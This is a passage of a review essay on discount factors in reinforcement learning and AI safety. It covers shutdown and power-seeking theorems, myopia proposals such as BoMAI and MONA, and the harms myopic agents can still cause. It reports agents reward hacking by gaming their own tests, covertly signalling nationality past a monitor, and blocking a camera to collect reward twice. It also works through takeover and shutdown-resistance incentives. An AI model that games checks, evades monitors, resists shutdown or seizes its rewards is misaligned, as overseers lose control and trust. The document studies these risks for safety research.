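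Better exploration can fix the first problem. In *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019), one form of extra guidance during training got the car to the top in 100% of trials. Another form did worse because it discouraged the car from moving away from the goal, which it must do to build up speed. In *How does the type of exploration-noise affect returns and exploration*, Hollenstein, Saveriano and colleagues (2021) compared two kinds of random action across a range of movement tasks and found large differences in reward and exploration between them.

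A penalty that depends only on time removes the trap, as it did on the six-position line. *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022) describes such a penalty in the classic version of Mountain Car, where the car loses 1 per step whether it pushes left, pushes right or does nothing.

A time penalty is less effective when there is also a penalty for force. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Mountaincarcontinuous* has a time penalty of 1 per step and a separate fuel penalty equal to the square of the force. If a designer simply adds the two, standing still loses 1 per step and full force loses 2. The 100-step trip is then better than standing still forever only if γ¹⁰⁰ > 1/2, or γ above about 0.993. This condition is stricter than in the original task, even though standing still is now penalized.

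### Discount factors in the training of language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, usually with a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1, and researchers rarely explore other values. Discounting is optional in this setting because every answer ends.

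Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many training methods treat each token as one step. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a discount factor γ below 1 would suppress the reward that matters, which comes at the end of the answer. At γ = 0.99 per token, a reward that arrives after 2,000 tokens shrinks to about two billionths of its original size.

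Discounting makes more sense for agents that work in turns, where each turn may be a search or a command to another program. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025), for example, discounts rewards from one turn to the next. A γ of 0.95 then gives an effective horizon of about 20 turns, however many tokens the agent writes.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, tested how this affects performance. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and computer applications in which an agent carries out requests such as changing an alarm. An attempt ends when the model declares the task complete or runs out of turns. They used their own training method and an earlier one, GiGPO, each with γ = 0.95 and γ = 1. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed, averaged over three training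 runs.

| Method | Model size (parameters) | γ = 0.95 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProCredit | 4 billion | 68.5 | 71.5 |
| ProCredit | 9 billion | 68.2 | 78.2 |
| ProCredit | 35 billion | 65.1 | 78.7 |
| GiGPO | 4 billion | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| GiGPO | 9 billion | 69.8 | 75.3 |
| GiGPO | 35 billion | 57.0 | 74.4 |

The differences for the smallest model are within the variation between runs. For the two larger models, both methods did clearly better without discounting.

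Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to the length of the attempts. With γ = 0.95, the final reward adds 0.63 to the credit for the first turn if the agent succeeds in 10 turns, but only 0.38 if it succeeds in 20. Training therefore favours the shortest successful attempts at the same task. With ProCredit, the discounted 4- and 9-billion-parameter models made attempts 9% and 20% shorter than models trained with a standard undiscounted method. Their losses were mostly on medium and hard tasks, which need more steps.

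These agents stopped too early, but they did not learn to avoid acting altogether. The proofs predict this, because AppWorld has no penalty for taking a turn and an agent that does nothing earns nothing. With a penalty of only 0.01 per turn and a reward of 1 for success on the twentieth turn, however, giving up at once would be the better policy for any γ below about 0.87.

Other experiments found smaller losses from discounting, or even a benefit. *Back to the Definition* (2026) raised γ from 0.8 to 0.99 on two sets of tasks. Success on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, rose only from 95.6% to 96.9%, and the score on WebShop, a simulated online shop, rose from 76.3 to 81.0. In *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), a small model learned to guess a number between 1 and 50, with a hint of "higher" or "lower" after each guess. Lower values of γ led to fewer guesses and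 moved the model towards binary search, the best strategy, which halves the remaining range each time. Discounting favours short attempts, so it helps when the shortest method is also reliable but does harm when the task needs many steps.

A language-model agent can also fail to learn to act at γ = 1. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones. If every attempt fails, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the task. As in Mountain Car, the agent never finds the reward, so training never steers it there. Ma and colleagues address this by rewarding partial progress. In their runs, 55% of the groups in which every attempt failed for the smallest model, and 39% for the middle one, contained attempts that differed in progress, so the model could still learn from them.

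None of these studies measures how often a language-model agent does nothing when it should act, and none uses a γ low enough to count as heavy discounting over a long task. A direct test, which may already exist, would add a small penalty per turn, lower γ in steps, and count the attempts in which the agent changes nothing. It would also need a control group at γ = 1 with the same penalty, because the penalty alone could discourage exploration.

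### Asking language models about money now or later

Several groups have instead asked already trained models to choose between money now and more money later. In the best-known test, from *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model values as much as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000 for a one-year delay, the model gives money a year away half the weight of money now.

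A hyperbolic curve fitted these weights closely for OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a constant discount factor fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic fit improved with model size. Mazeika and colleagues left out models whose choices were too inconsistent to produce a curve. They conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future.

The shape of the discount curve alone doesn't support that conclusion, because a model's patience depends on how steep its curve is. A hyperbolic chooser with κ = 1 per month gives money five years away a weight of 1.6%, while a constant γ of 0.99 per month gives it 55%.

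*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard questionnaire of 27 money choices to measure how steeply language models discount. The models had a discount rate κ below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At these rates, a delayed sum loses half its value after more than 200 days for the models and about 77 days for people. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with survey results from 53 countries and also found the models more patient than most people. For four of the seven, however, the estimated yearly or monthly discount factor was above 1, so a sum would be worth more to them the later it comes.

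Other results cast doubt on whether models have a stable preference to measure. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grew or the delay shrank. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a deadline and a choice between 20,000 dollars in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The 4-billion-parameter model they studied most closely chose the larger sum about half the time, depending mainly on which option was presented first. Only the leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

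Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of options in both orders and averaged the answers. This cancels a preference for the first option, but it also makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) cites a study by Cedro and co-authors in which models differed in how they traded waiting time against money.

Even a consistent answer would not reveal the γ used in training, because that γ applies to tokens or turns, while the questions are about months. If developers trained GPT-4o with γ = 1, as is usual, its hyperbolic curve must have another source, possibly text about human behaviour. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model explained its switch from the earlier to the later payment as a common human pattern and named hyperbolic discounting. Such explanations are weak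 evidence of what produced the choice, but they show that the model can describe the pattern it might be copying.

Researchers can also shift these choices without further training. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the internal activity of their 4-billion-parameter model and raised the odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) applies the same technique to 768 requests for advice on whether to take money now or later. The technique does not change the γ used in training, so the answers cannot directly measure it.

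Stated preferences also do not reliably predict what a model does. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that Mazeika and colleagues asked models which outcome they preferred but did not observe what they chose when the choice had consequences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested the connection with seven newer models, though not for choices about time. The models again ranked outcomes consistently. Zhou and Ackerman then gave them writing tasks and promised that the best entry would bring about an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done under a plain instruction to make an effort won 76.8% of its comparisons.

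Promising that success would fund something harmful did make the work worse. Entries written under that promise won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no such consequence, and some models refused to write at all. These tasks involved no delay, so impatience cannot explain the refusals or the weaker work.

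## The argument that shortsighted agents are safer, and its price in usefulness

An agent that discounts heavily turns down repairs, long projects and experiments because they lose reward before they gain any. Some safety researchers see an advantage in this, because gaining power, resisting shutdown and deceiving an overseer also tend to take effort now and bring a benefit later. The same discounting should lead the agent to turn these down too.

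### Deception as an investment

*Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay about agents that ignore later reward, describes deception as giving up reward now to get more later. For example, an AI system that hides its real aims during training must behave well until its developers trust it enough to deploy it, and it benefits only then. The essay models this tradeoff with a button that gives the agent a reward of 1 in the current episode (one run of the task) and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that doesn't press it gives up a little now for more later, as a deceiver does, so the designer wants an agent that always presses.

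An agent that maximises its discounted reward refrains whenever 10γ > 1, that is, whenever γ is above 0.1 per episode. It would therefore still refrain at γ = 0.5, which was low enough to stop the workshop repair. The essay concentrates on agents with γ = 0, for which no later loss can outweigh the immediate reward of 1. Its standard example is an agent that imitates a person. With γ = 0, this agent would never imitate badly now to make later imitation easier.

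Discounting weights a reward only by when it arrives, so it treats useful and harmful investments alike. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step from its ordinary work. A useful project, such as building a better tool, would earn nothing for 20 steps and then 0.8 per step forever. Taking over the computer that issues the rewards would also earn nothing for 20 steps, then the maximum of 1 per step forever. The project is better than ordinary work if 0.8γ²⁰ > 0.5, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.977. The takeover is better than ordinary work if γ²⁰ > 0.5, or γ above about 0.966. The table gives the discounted value of each plan, including a slower takeover that needs 40 steps.

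| Discount factor γ | Ordinary work | Useful project | Takeover in 20 steps | Takeover in 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.97 | 16.7 | 14.5 | 18.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.98 | 25 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 22.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 65.4 | 81.8 | 66.9 |

At γ = 0.95, discounting rules out both the takeover and the useful project, so the agent keeps to its ordinary work. At γ = 0.97, it chooses the 20-step takeover over the project. The takeover has a larger payoff after the same delay, so no value of γ makes the project the better option for the agent.

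If the takeover needs 40 steps, the agent chooses the useful project for any γ between about 0.977 and 0.989. But the designer has to know how long a takeover would take to find this range, and a more capable agent could presumably do it faster.

### How patience affects the value of open options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, studied whether agents with many different goals have a common reason to keep their options open. They fixed a map of states and actions, drew a reward for each state at random from the same distribution, and worked out the share of reward functions for which each action was optimal. They defined a state's power as the average discounted value an optimal agent could get from there, excluding the state's own reward and scaled to a value per step.

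In one of their examples, the agent can move from one state directly to either of two final states, where it then stays. From another state, it can reach any of three final states, but only after waiting a step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of two final states has an average reward of 2/3, and the best of three has an average of 3/4. The state with two choices has a power of 2/3 at any γ, while the state with three has a power of 1/2 + γ/4. The wider choice therefore gives more power only if γ is above 2/3.

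Patience also affects how often keeping options open is optimal. In another example, the agent can go directly to a final state, or pass through an intermediate state and then choose between two final states. Keeping the choice open is optimal for (3+γ)/6 of reward functions, a share that rises from about one half when γ is near 0 to two thirds when γ is near 1.

Turner and colleagues apply this reasoning to shutdown. Their agent can reach 11 final states, one of which represents shutdown. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so a Blackwell-optimal policy avoids shutdown for 10 out of 11 reward functions. This holds even if preventing shutdown takes elaborate preparation, because a γ close enough to 1 gives little weight to a temporary loss.

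At lower values of γ, the length of the preparation matters. Suppose the agent must pass through 20 intermediate states, each with its own random reward between 0 and 1, before it can choose among the ten other final states. The share of reward functions that favour prevention is then

(1 − γ²⁰)/2 + (10/11)γ²⁰,

which is 83% at γ = 0.99, 55% at γ = 0.9 and 50% at γ = 0.5. It never falls below one half, because the rewards along the way are as likely to be better than the reward for shutdown as worse. Impatience removes the general tendency to avoid shutdown, but it doesn't create a tendency to accept it. An impatient agent accepts shutdown reliably only if prevention loses reward at the start.

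Turner and colleagues also prove that some of the tendency exists at every γ between 0 and 1. More reward functions favour one action over another if it offers a copy of every option the other offers, with the same timing, plus at least one more. Their result about long-term options holds only for γ close enough to 1. They give an example with γ = 0.12 in which more reward functions favour a state with no further choices than favour a state with one.

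The proofs assume that there are finitely many states, that the agent can observe all of them and follows an optimal policy, and that rewards are independent from state to state. Turner and colleagues accept that learned policies are rarely optimal, so their theorems do not prove that real agents will seek power. They suspect that realistic goals favour survival too, because a switched-off agent gets no reward for cleaning a room or making coffee.

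### What a patient agent will pay to stay on

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, starts from assumptions about an agent's preferences instead of from random rewards. The agent has a shutdown button that people may press. The agent can leave the button alone, try to keep it from being pressed, or try to get it pressed.

If an agent loses nothing by interfering with its shutdown button, it will reliably prevent a press if it prefers to stay on and cause one if it prefers shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates this theorem and adds that many agents plausibly expect to do more good while running, and so would prevent shutdown. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent plans by predicting its own later choices and doesn't mind tampering with the button in itself. Heavy discounting gives no protection here, because even an agent with γ = 0.01 prefers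 continuing to shutdown if it expects any reward from continuing and none after shutdown.

When interfering means giving up some benefit, the agent's patience determines how much it will give up. Thornley's theorem about patience requires that the agent can rank any two outcomes, and that its rankings are consistent with one another and don't depend on what else is available. The agent must also be indifferent between two runs that bring the same benefit at every step and end in shutdown at the same time. Finally, it must be patient in at least some cases, meaning that it would give up a benefit now for a larger one later.

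The proof starts with a case where the agent would make such a sacrifice, then considers how the agent ranks continuing against being shut down. If the agent ranks continuing at least as high, it would also make the sacrifice in order to continue and collect the larger benefit. If it ranks shutdown at least as high, it would make the sacrifice to be shut down instead of continuing with a somewhat worse future. In both cases the agent would make a sacrifice to influence the button. A more patient agent would make a given sacrifice for a smaller later benefit.

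Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now, and it considers a step with no discoveries no better than being shut down, so it would give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. With ordinary discounting, it would give up as many as 101γ facts, or about 91 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.1.

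If the agent can prevent shutdown permanently and discovers one fact per step, staying on is worth γ/(1−γ) to it. This is exactly the most it would give up for a useful improvement that adds a reward of 1 per step. Any γ high enough for the agent to give up 50 for that improvement is therefore also high enough for it to give up 50 to avoid shutdown.

A designer might try to offset this by training the agent to dislike tampering with the button. Thornley doubts that anyone could confirm that the dislike was strong and general enough. An agent could keep people from pressing the button in many ways, including misleading arguments, threats and decoy buttons, and a patient agent would give up a lot to find one that the training didn't cover.

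### A hard cutoff instead of a discount factor

An agent with γ = 0 doesn't meet Thornley's condition of patience, and it has no reason to influence a button that affects only later steps. But it also can't plan for the next step. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, propose an agent with a longer but finite horizon. It counts every reward in its current episode in full and gives no weight to anything afterwards.

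The agent, called BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is closed, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. The agent can therefore affect the outside world only after it has received all the rewards it is designed to maximize, so gaining power over the outside world would not increase them.

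The cutoff makes the agent ignore all rewards after the episode ends, whereas under heavy discounting with a γ above 0, a large enough later reward can still outweigh any immediate loss. Within the episode, the agent can be fully patient, so it would repair the worn machine as long as more than six steps remained. Because each episode has a fixed end, the agent also avoids the endless postponement that a moving window can cause.

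Like the Mentee agent, BoMAI explores by handing control to a human mentor, though for a whole episode at a time. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar guarantee, that in the long run its reward per episode will at least match the mentor's. They expect it to do far better, because it would draw every possible conclusion from its observations. Given enough data about cancer, for instance, it might propose treatments the mentor would never have thought of.

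The proof assumes that the agent's initial hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true way of acting. To satisfy this, the agent would have to simulate the entire world many times over, so nobody could build it as described. The safety result needs a further assumption about the agent's models and holds only in the limit, so early on the agent might wrongly believe that events outside the room can raise its current reward. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same agent, offers only informal arguments about this period. According to these arguments, the agent should quickly learn that opening the door early ends its reward, especially if the mentor demonstrates this.

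This design limits the agent's usefulness because the operator has to assign all the rewards before leaving the room. If the agent proposes a research programme, it earns reward for how promising the proposal looks to the operator, not for results that arrive years later.

### A proposal to restrict long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) base a policy on the concern about patience. They argue that reinforcement-learning agents are especially dangerous if they plan over long periods far better than people do. If developers tell such an agent to maximise its reward but might at some point withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove people's control over it. Long-term planning agents of other kinds have a similar incentive.

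Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that safety tests are unlikely to reveal this danger in a sufficiently capable agent. They therefore propose that governments ban developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting. *Position* (2025) suggests a related criterion, regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously.

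A rule against long-term planning could not rely on γ alone. Language models are usually trained with γ = 1, where the length of an episode sets the effective limit on planning in training. A regulator would have to consider γ, episode length and how capable the agent is. The proposal would also rule out useful agents that need to plan long-term, and its supporters accept this loss because of the risk of extinction.

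### Letting an overseer look ahead

Much useful work takes a long time, so an agent too impatient to seize power may also be too impatient to do its job. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, raise this problem for agents that prefer to shut down after a set period. They suspect there may be no period that is both long enough for the agent to remain capable and short enough to be safe.

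In *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this trade-off by getting the foresight from an overseer. At each step, training maximises only the immediate reward plus an approval score for how much the overseer expects the action to improve future prospects. This amounts to setting γ = 0 and changing the reward.

In the workshop, an agent with γ = 0 never repairs, because a repair has an immediate reward of −4 and neglect has a reward of 1. If the overseer adds an approval reward of 10 for repairing a worn machine, the repair is worth 6 and the agent makes it. The agent has no such reason to start a takeover, because it gives later rewards no weight and the overseer presumably wouldn't approve of the early steps.

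Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer doesn't want. They focused on hacks that need several steps, where an early action earns little by itself but lets a later one earn a high reward. For each task, they compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, which used the same rewards at each step but also credited early actions with later rewards.

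In one task, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It was rewarded for correct tests and for code that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, more thorough tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

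In a loan task, the same kind of model had to summarise an application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision matched nationality every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's tight budget favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's doubtfully. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality didn't catch this. With MONA, the model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application hardly affected the results.

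The third task allowed longer plans. A simulated agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earned 1 for each box and lost 0.01 per step, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. An agent that first blocked the camera could push in both boxes and collect the reward twice. With accurate approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera.

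The researchers also used this task to simulate an overseer with poor foresight, by adding noise to the approval. As the noise increased, short-horizon agents more often failed to complete the task. A longer horizon restored their performance, and even with a lot of noise, some horizons let the agent succeed without cheating. The designer then has to find such a horizon, much as a designer using discounting has to find a γ that allows the useful project but not the takeover.

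Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA that counts the reward from a limited number of steps and adds the overseer's approval. This window of steps moves forward with the agent, so in principle it could bring back the endless postponement that Lattimore and Hutter found. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the window's effects are hard to predict.

The overseer also has to judge plans without seeing how they turn out, because approval based on outcomes restores the incentives that the short horizon removed. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval in the loan task on decisions by a fixed copy of the model, the agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and the cheating returned.

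This restriction limits what the agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, helped by a move that experts first thought was a mistake. An overseer would probably not have approved that move in advance, so a MONA agent would have had difficulty learning it. Farquhar and colleagues still expect that MONA agents could outperform humans, since judging a plan is often easier than devising one. For current systems, they recommend better monitoring rather than MONA.

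The experiments give good evidence that MONA can prevent cheating that spans several steps, at least in environments designed to encourage it. They give less evidence that approval can replace optimizing for later rewards on a long project, because the two language-model tasks had only two steps each, and in the box task the researchers derived the approval from a policy that already solved the problem correctly.

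### Patience within a run, neutrality about its length

Thornley and colleagues try to keep the agent patient while removing its preference for a longer run. Their agent should prefer some runs to others of the same length, but have no preference between runs of different lengths. It can then care about later reward within a run without having a reason to extend the run. Their approach drops the assumption in Thornley's theorem that the agent can rank any two outcomes.

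By "no preference", Thornley and colleagues mean that the agent chooses at random. Their training method rewards this by having the agent repeat the same task many times and reducing the reward for lengths it has chosen often. In run i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant below 1, N is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the first two runs were short. In the third run, the method multiplies the reward by 0.9 if the agent chooses a short run again and by 1.11 if it chooses a long one.

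The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as it can in the time available.

The experiments used small grids with coins of different values. In the main example, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Both the new agents and a comparison group with an ordinary reward used γ = 0.95 within each run. Neutrality measures how evenly an agent divides its choices between the two lengths. Usefulness is the share of the available discounted coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Both have a maximum of 1, and the table gives averages over ten agents of each kind.

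| Training reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Adjusted for run length | 0.995 | 0.900 |

The ordinary agents almost always delayed shutdown, while the new agents did so about half the time. The new agents learned to collect coins about as quickly, so Thornley and colleagues conclude that neutrality reduced usefulness only slightly. But their measure of usefulness misses part of the loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length. An agent that always delays shutdown can collect 3 per run, while one that does so half the time averages at most 2.5.

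The method does not require the designer to know exactly how much reward each length offers. When Thornley and colleagues stopped correcting for the reward available at each length and varied one coin's value from a tenth to ten times the other's, neutrality stayed above 0.5. At 0.5, an agent choosing between two lengths picks one about 89% of the time and the other about 11%.

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses at random whether to delay shutdown need not be dangerous when deployed, because real choices only change the probabilities of different run lengths and resisting shutdown usually requires some sacrifice. An agent with no preference between lengths should not give anything up to shift those probabilities, just as a person who is happy to decide by tossing a coin has no reason to pay someone to bias it. If resistance requires even a small sacrifice, the agent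 should allow shutdown however patient it is within a run.

This argument depends on further assumptions about how advanced agents choose under uncertainty, and Thornley and colleagues call it somewhat speculative. Thornley develops the theory in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). In the May 2026 version of the gridworld paper, Thornley and colleagues still leave for future work both training neural networks this way and testing whether agents based on language models meet the assumptions.

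## The argument that shortsighted or idle agents can still cause harm

Heavy discounting blocks a harmful plan that loses reward first and gains it later, for the same reason it blocks a repair. The safety case for impatience depends on harmful plans having this pattern. But some harmful acts lose almost no reward at the start, and others earn reward immediately and do their damage later, which the agent barely counts.

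### Harm that is cheap or pays at once

Suppose an agent that runs a workshop has to get rid of used solvent. Pouring it down the drain gains 1 now compared with proper disposal, but 50 steps later the polluted groundwater brings a loss of 100. The agent pours if 1 > 100γ⁵⁰, which holds for γ below about 0.912. It counts the loss as 0.52 at γ = 0.9, so it pours, and as 60.5 at γ = 0.99, so it disposes of the solvent properly.

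This calculation assumes that the agent's reward includes the loss. If the pollution harms somebody else and the reward leaves out that harm, the agent pours at every γ.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, Carlsmith gives the example of a user who wants help building a bomb. Developers want the system to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. An agent with γ = 0.99 per day has an effective horizon of 100 days, and it would accept a loss of 8 quadrillion in ten years in exchange for a reward of 1 today. It would need a daily γ of about 0.9998 to give the explosion half the weight of an immediate one.

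Harmful plans with a late payoff can also get through if they are cheap. The 20-step takeover in the previous section cost the agent all its ordinary reward of 0.5 per step while it prepared. Suppose instead that it can prepare while doing most of its ordinary work, and gives up only δ per step. It then goes ahead if

δ < 0.5γ²⁰/(1−γ²⁰).

The largest sacrifice the agent will accept is about 0.28 per step at γ = 0.95, 0.07 at γ = 0.9 and half a millionth at γ = 0.5. With heavier discounting, a smaller sacrifice is enough to deter the agent, but a plan that requires no sacrifice is still worthwhile at any γ above zero.

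An agent with γ = 0 can even accumulate power without planning to, if the action with the highest immediate reward also adds to its resources. If those resources grow by 5% per step, they multiply by about 130 in 100 steps.

Recommender systems, which choose what to show people online, are a real example of shortsighted optimisation with side effects. According to *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), they have traditionally served users' current desires, and the usual engagement measures give no value to changes in what users want. A shortsighted recommender is therefore not penalised for causing such changes. The same paper considers recommenders that optimise long-term engagement a particularly poor choice for avoiding unwanted changes, so lengthening the horizon would not fix this.

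The best reply is to have an overseer penalise the agent, when it acts, for the harm that will follow, much as Farquhar and colleagues use approval. A penalty of 2 for pouring solvent down the drain is enough to deter the agent even at γ = 0. Carlsmith argues that people can supervise shortsighted systems this way even on tasks they could not do themselves. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year. They may not know how, but if they can recognise a good next step, an AI system that cares only about their immediate approval does best by proposing good steps. If they are sometimes fooled, Carlsmith expects the system to propose plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans for a takeover.

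However, an overseer who has never heard of groundwater pollution will not penalize an agent for causing it. Carlsmith also concedes that some tasks may be too hard to check, and that someone could fairly easily turn a powerful shortsighted system into a dangerous long-term planner.

### What fits inside a short horizon

Some writers on AI safety argue that shortening an agent's horizon first makes it more dangerous and only later makes it safer. They start with an agent whose goals match what people want, and say a long horizon is best for it. A shorter horizon leads the agent to destroy resources for short-term gain, while a very short one leaves it unable to do anything very destructive.

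Lowering the discount factor γ can make an agent start causing harm and then stop, as in this example. Suppose people get a benefit of 1 per step from a forest, and the agent's reward reflects this exactly. The agent can instead spend 5 steps building a road, earning nothing meanwhile, and then cut down all the trees for a single reward of 20, after which the forest is worth nothing. Leaving the forest alone is worth 1/(1−γ) and cutting it down is worth 20γ⁵. At γ = 0.95 these values are 20 and 15.5, so the agent leaves the forest alone. At γ = 0.9 they are 10 and 11.8, so it cuts the forest down. At γ = 0.6 they are 2.5 and 1.6, so it leaves the forest alone again, because the reward for cutting is now discounted too heavily over the 5 steps of road building.

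The dangerous range of γ here runs from about 0.70 to 0.93. For a more capable agent that can build the road in one step, the range widens to about 0.05 to 0.95. An agent that needs no road cuts down the forest at every γ below 0.95, however impatient it is.

Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform, over three days in July 2026. The breach is evidence that agents can cause serious harm within a short task, but it is not evidence about discounting.

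A designer can respond by lowering γ as the agent gets faster. The agent in the earlier example chooses between ordinary work at 0.5 per step, a useful project that eventually earns 0.8 per step, and a takeover that eventually earns 1. The table gives the values of γ at which it chooses the useful project.

| Agent | Steps for the project | Steps for a takeover | γ at which it chooses the project |
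|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 40 | 0.977 to 0.989 |
| Twice as fast at both | 10 | 20 | 0.954 to 0.978 |
| Four times as fast at both | 5 | 10 | 0.910 to 0.956 |
| Twice as fast at takeover only | 20 | 20 | none |

At γ = 0.985, the original agent works on the project. If it becomes twice as fast at everything and nobody changes γ, it chooses the takeover. Lowering γ to 0.965 makes it choose the project again, so the designer can fix the problem if the agent's speeds at the project and the takeover improve together and the designer notices in time. But the designer has to measure how quickly the agent could take over, which is awkward to test, and a weaker agent's record doesn't help.

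Ending the episode at a fixed time doesn't avoid this problem by itself. A one-day episode deters a takeover that needs a week, but not one that needs an hour and raises the reward for the rest of the day. The sealed room in Cohen and colleagues' proposal is meant to prevent such quick takeovers with physical barriers, and Carlsmith likewise assumes in his billion-dollar example that the system isn't powerful enough to seize control of its rewards.

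### When doing nothing does damage

An agent can also cause harm by staying idle when people rely on it to act. Suppose an agent looks after a dam and can give up a reward of 1 now to seal a crack that would otherwise bring a loss of 100 after 50 steps. The arithmetic is the same as for the solvent, because discounting reduces a future loss equally whether the agent causes it or allows it, so the agent leaves the crack alone at any γ below about 0.912.

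Power grids provide measured examples. In a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), agents control a simulated grid and try to prevent blackouts. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) explains that an agent's costs include a penalty for blackouts, and that an agent whose costs match those of doing nothing scores zero. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) compared several agents on 24 test scenarios, with 30 random variations of each. One of the more advanced agents scored about 49, while the idle agent scored 0. However, some agents that did act got through only a handful of scenarios without failure.

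Shortsighted control does well on the same task. A common baseline, the greedy agent, simulates the grid one step ahead and picks the action with the best immediate reward or the lowest load on the busiest line. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it gets good results, and a trained agent that comes close to it is usually quite good. Presumably this works because switching a line changes the loads almost at once, so the agent doesn't need to look far ahead.

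Designers sometimes use inaction as the standard for harmless behaviour, and the results depend on what exactly they count as inaction. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, change the agent's reward from r to

r − βd,

where d measures how far the world has moved from a comparison state and β sets the size of the penalty. Their preferred measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. Their null action has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

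Experiments in small simulated worlds tested three comparison states. The first is the world's starting state. The second is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The third, called stepwise inaction, is the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry diner while the agent must walk to a goal square. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the world with its starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the diner eating it would be an irreversible change. When they instead used either of the two comparisons with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, it left the dish alone, since the diner would have eaten it anyway.

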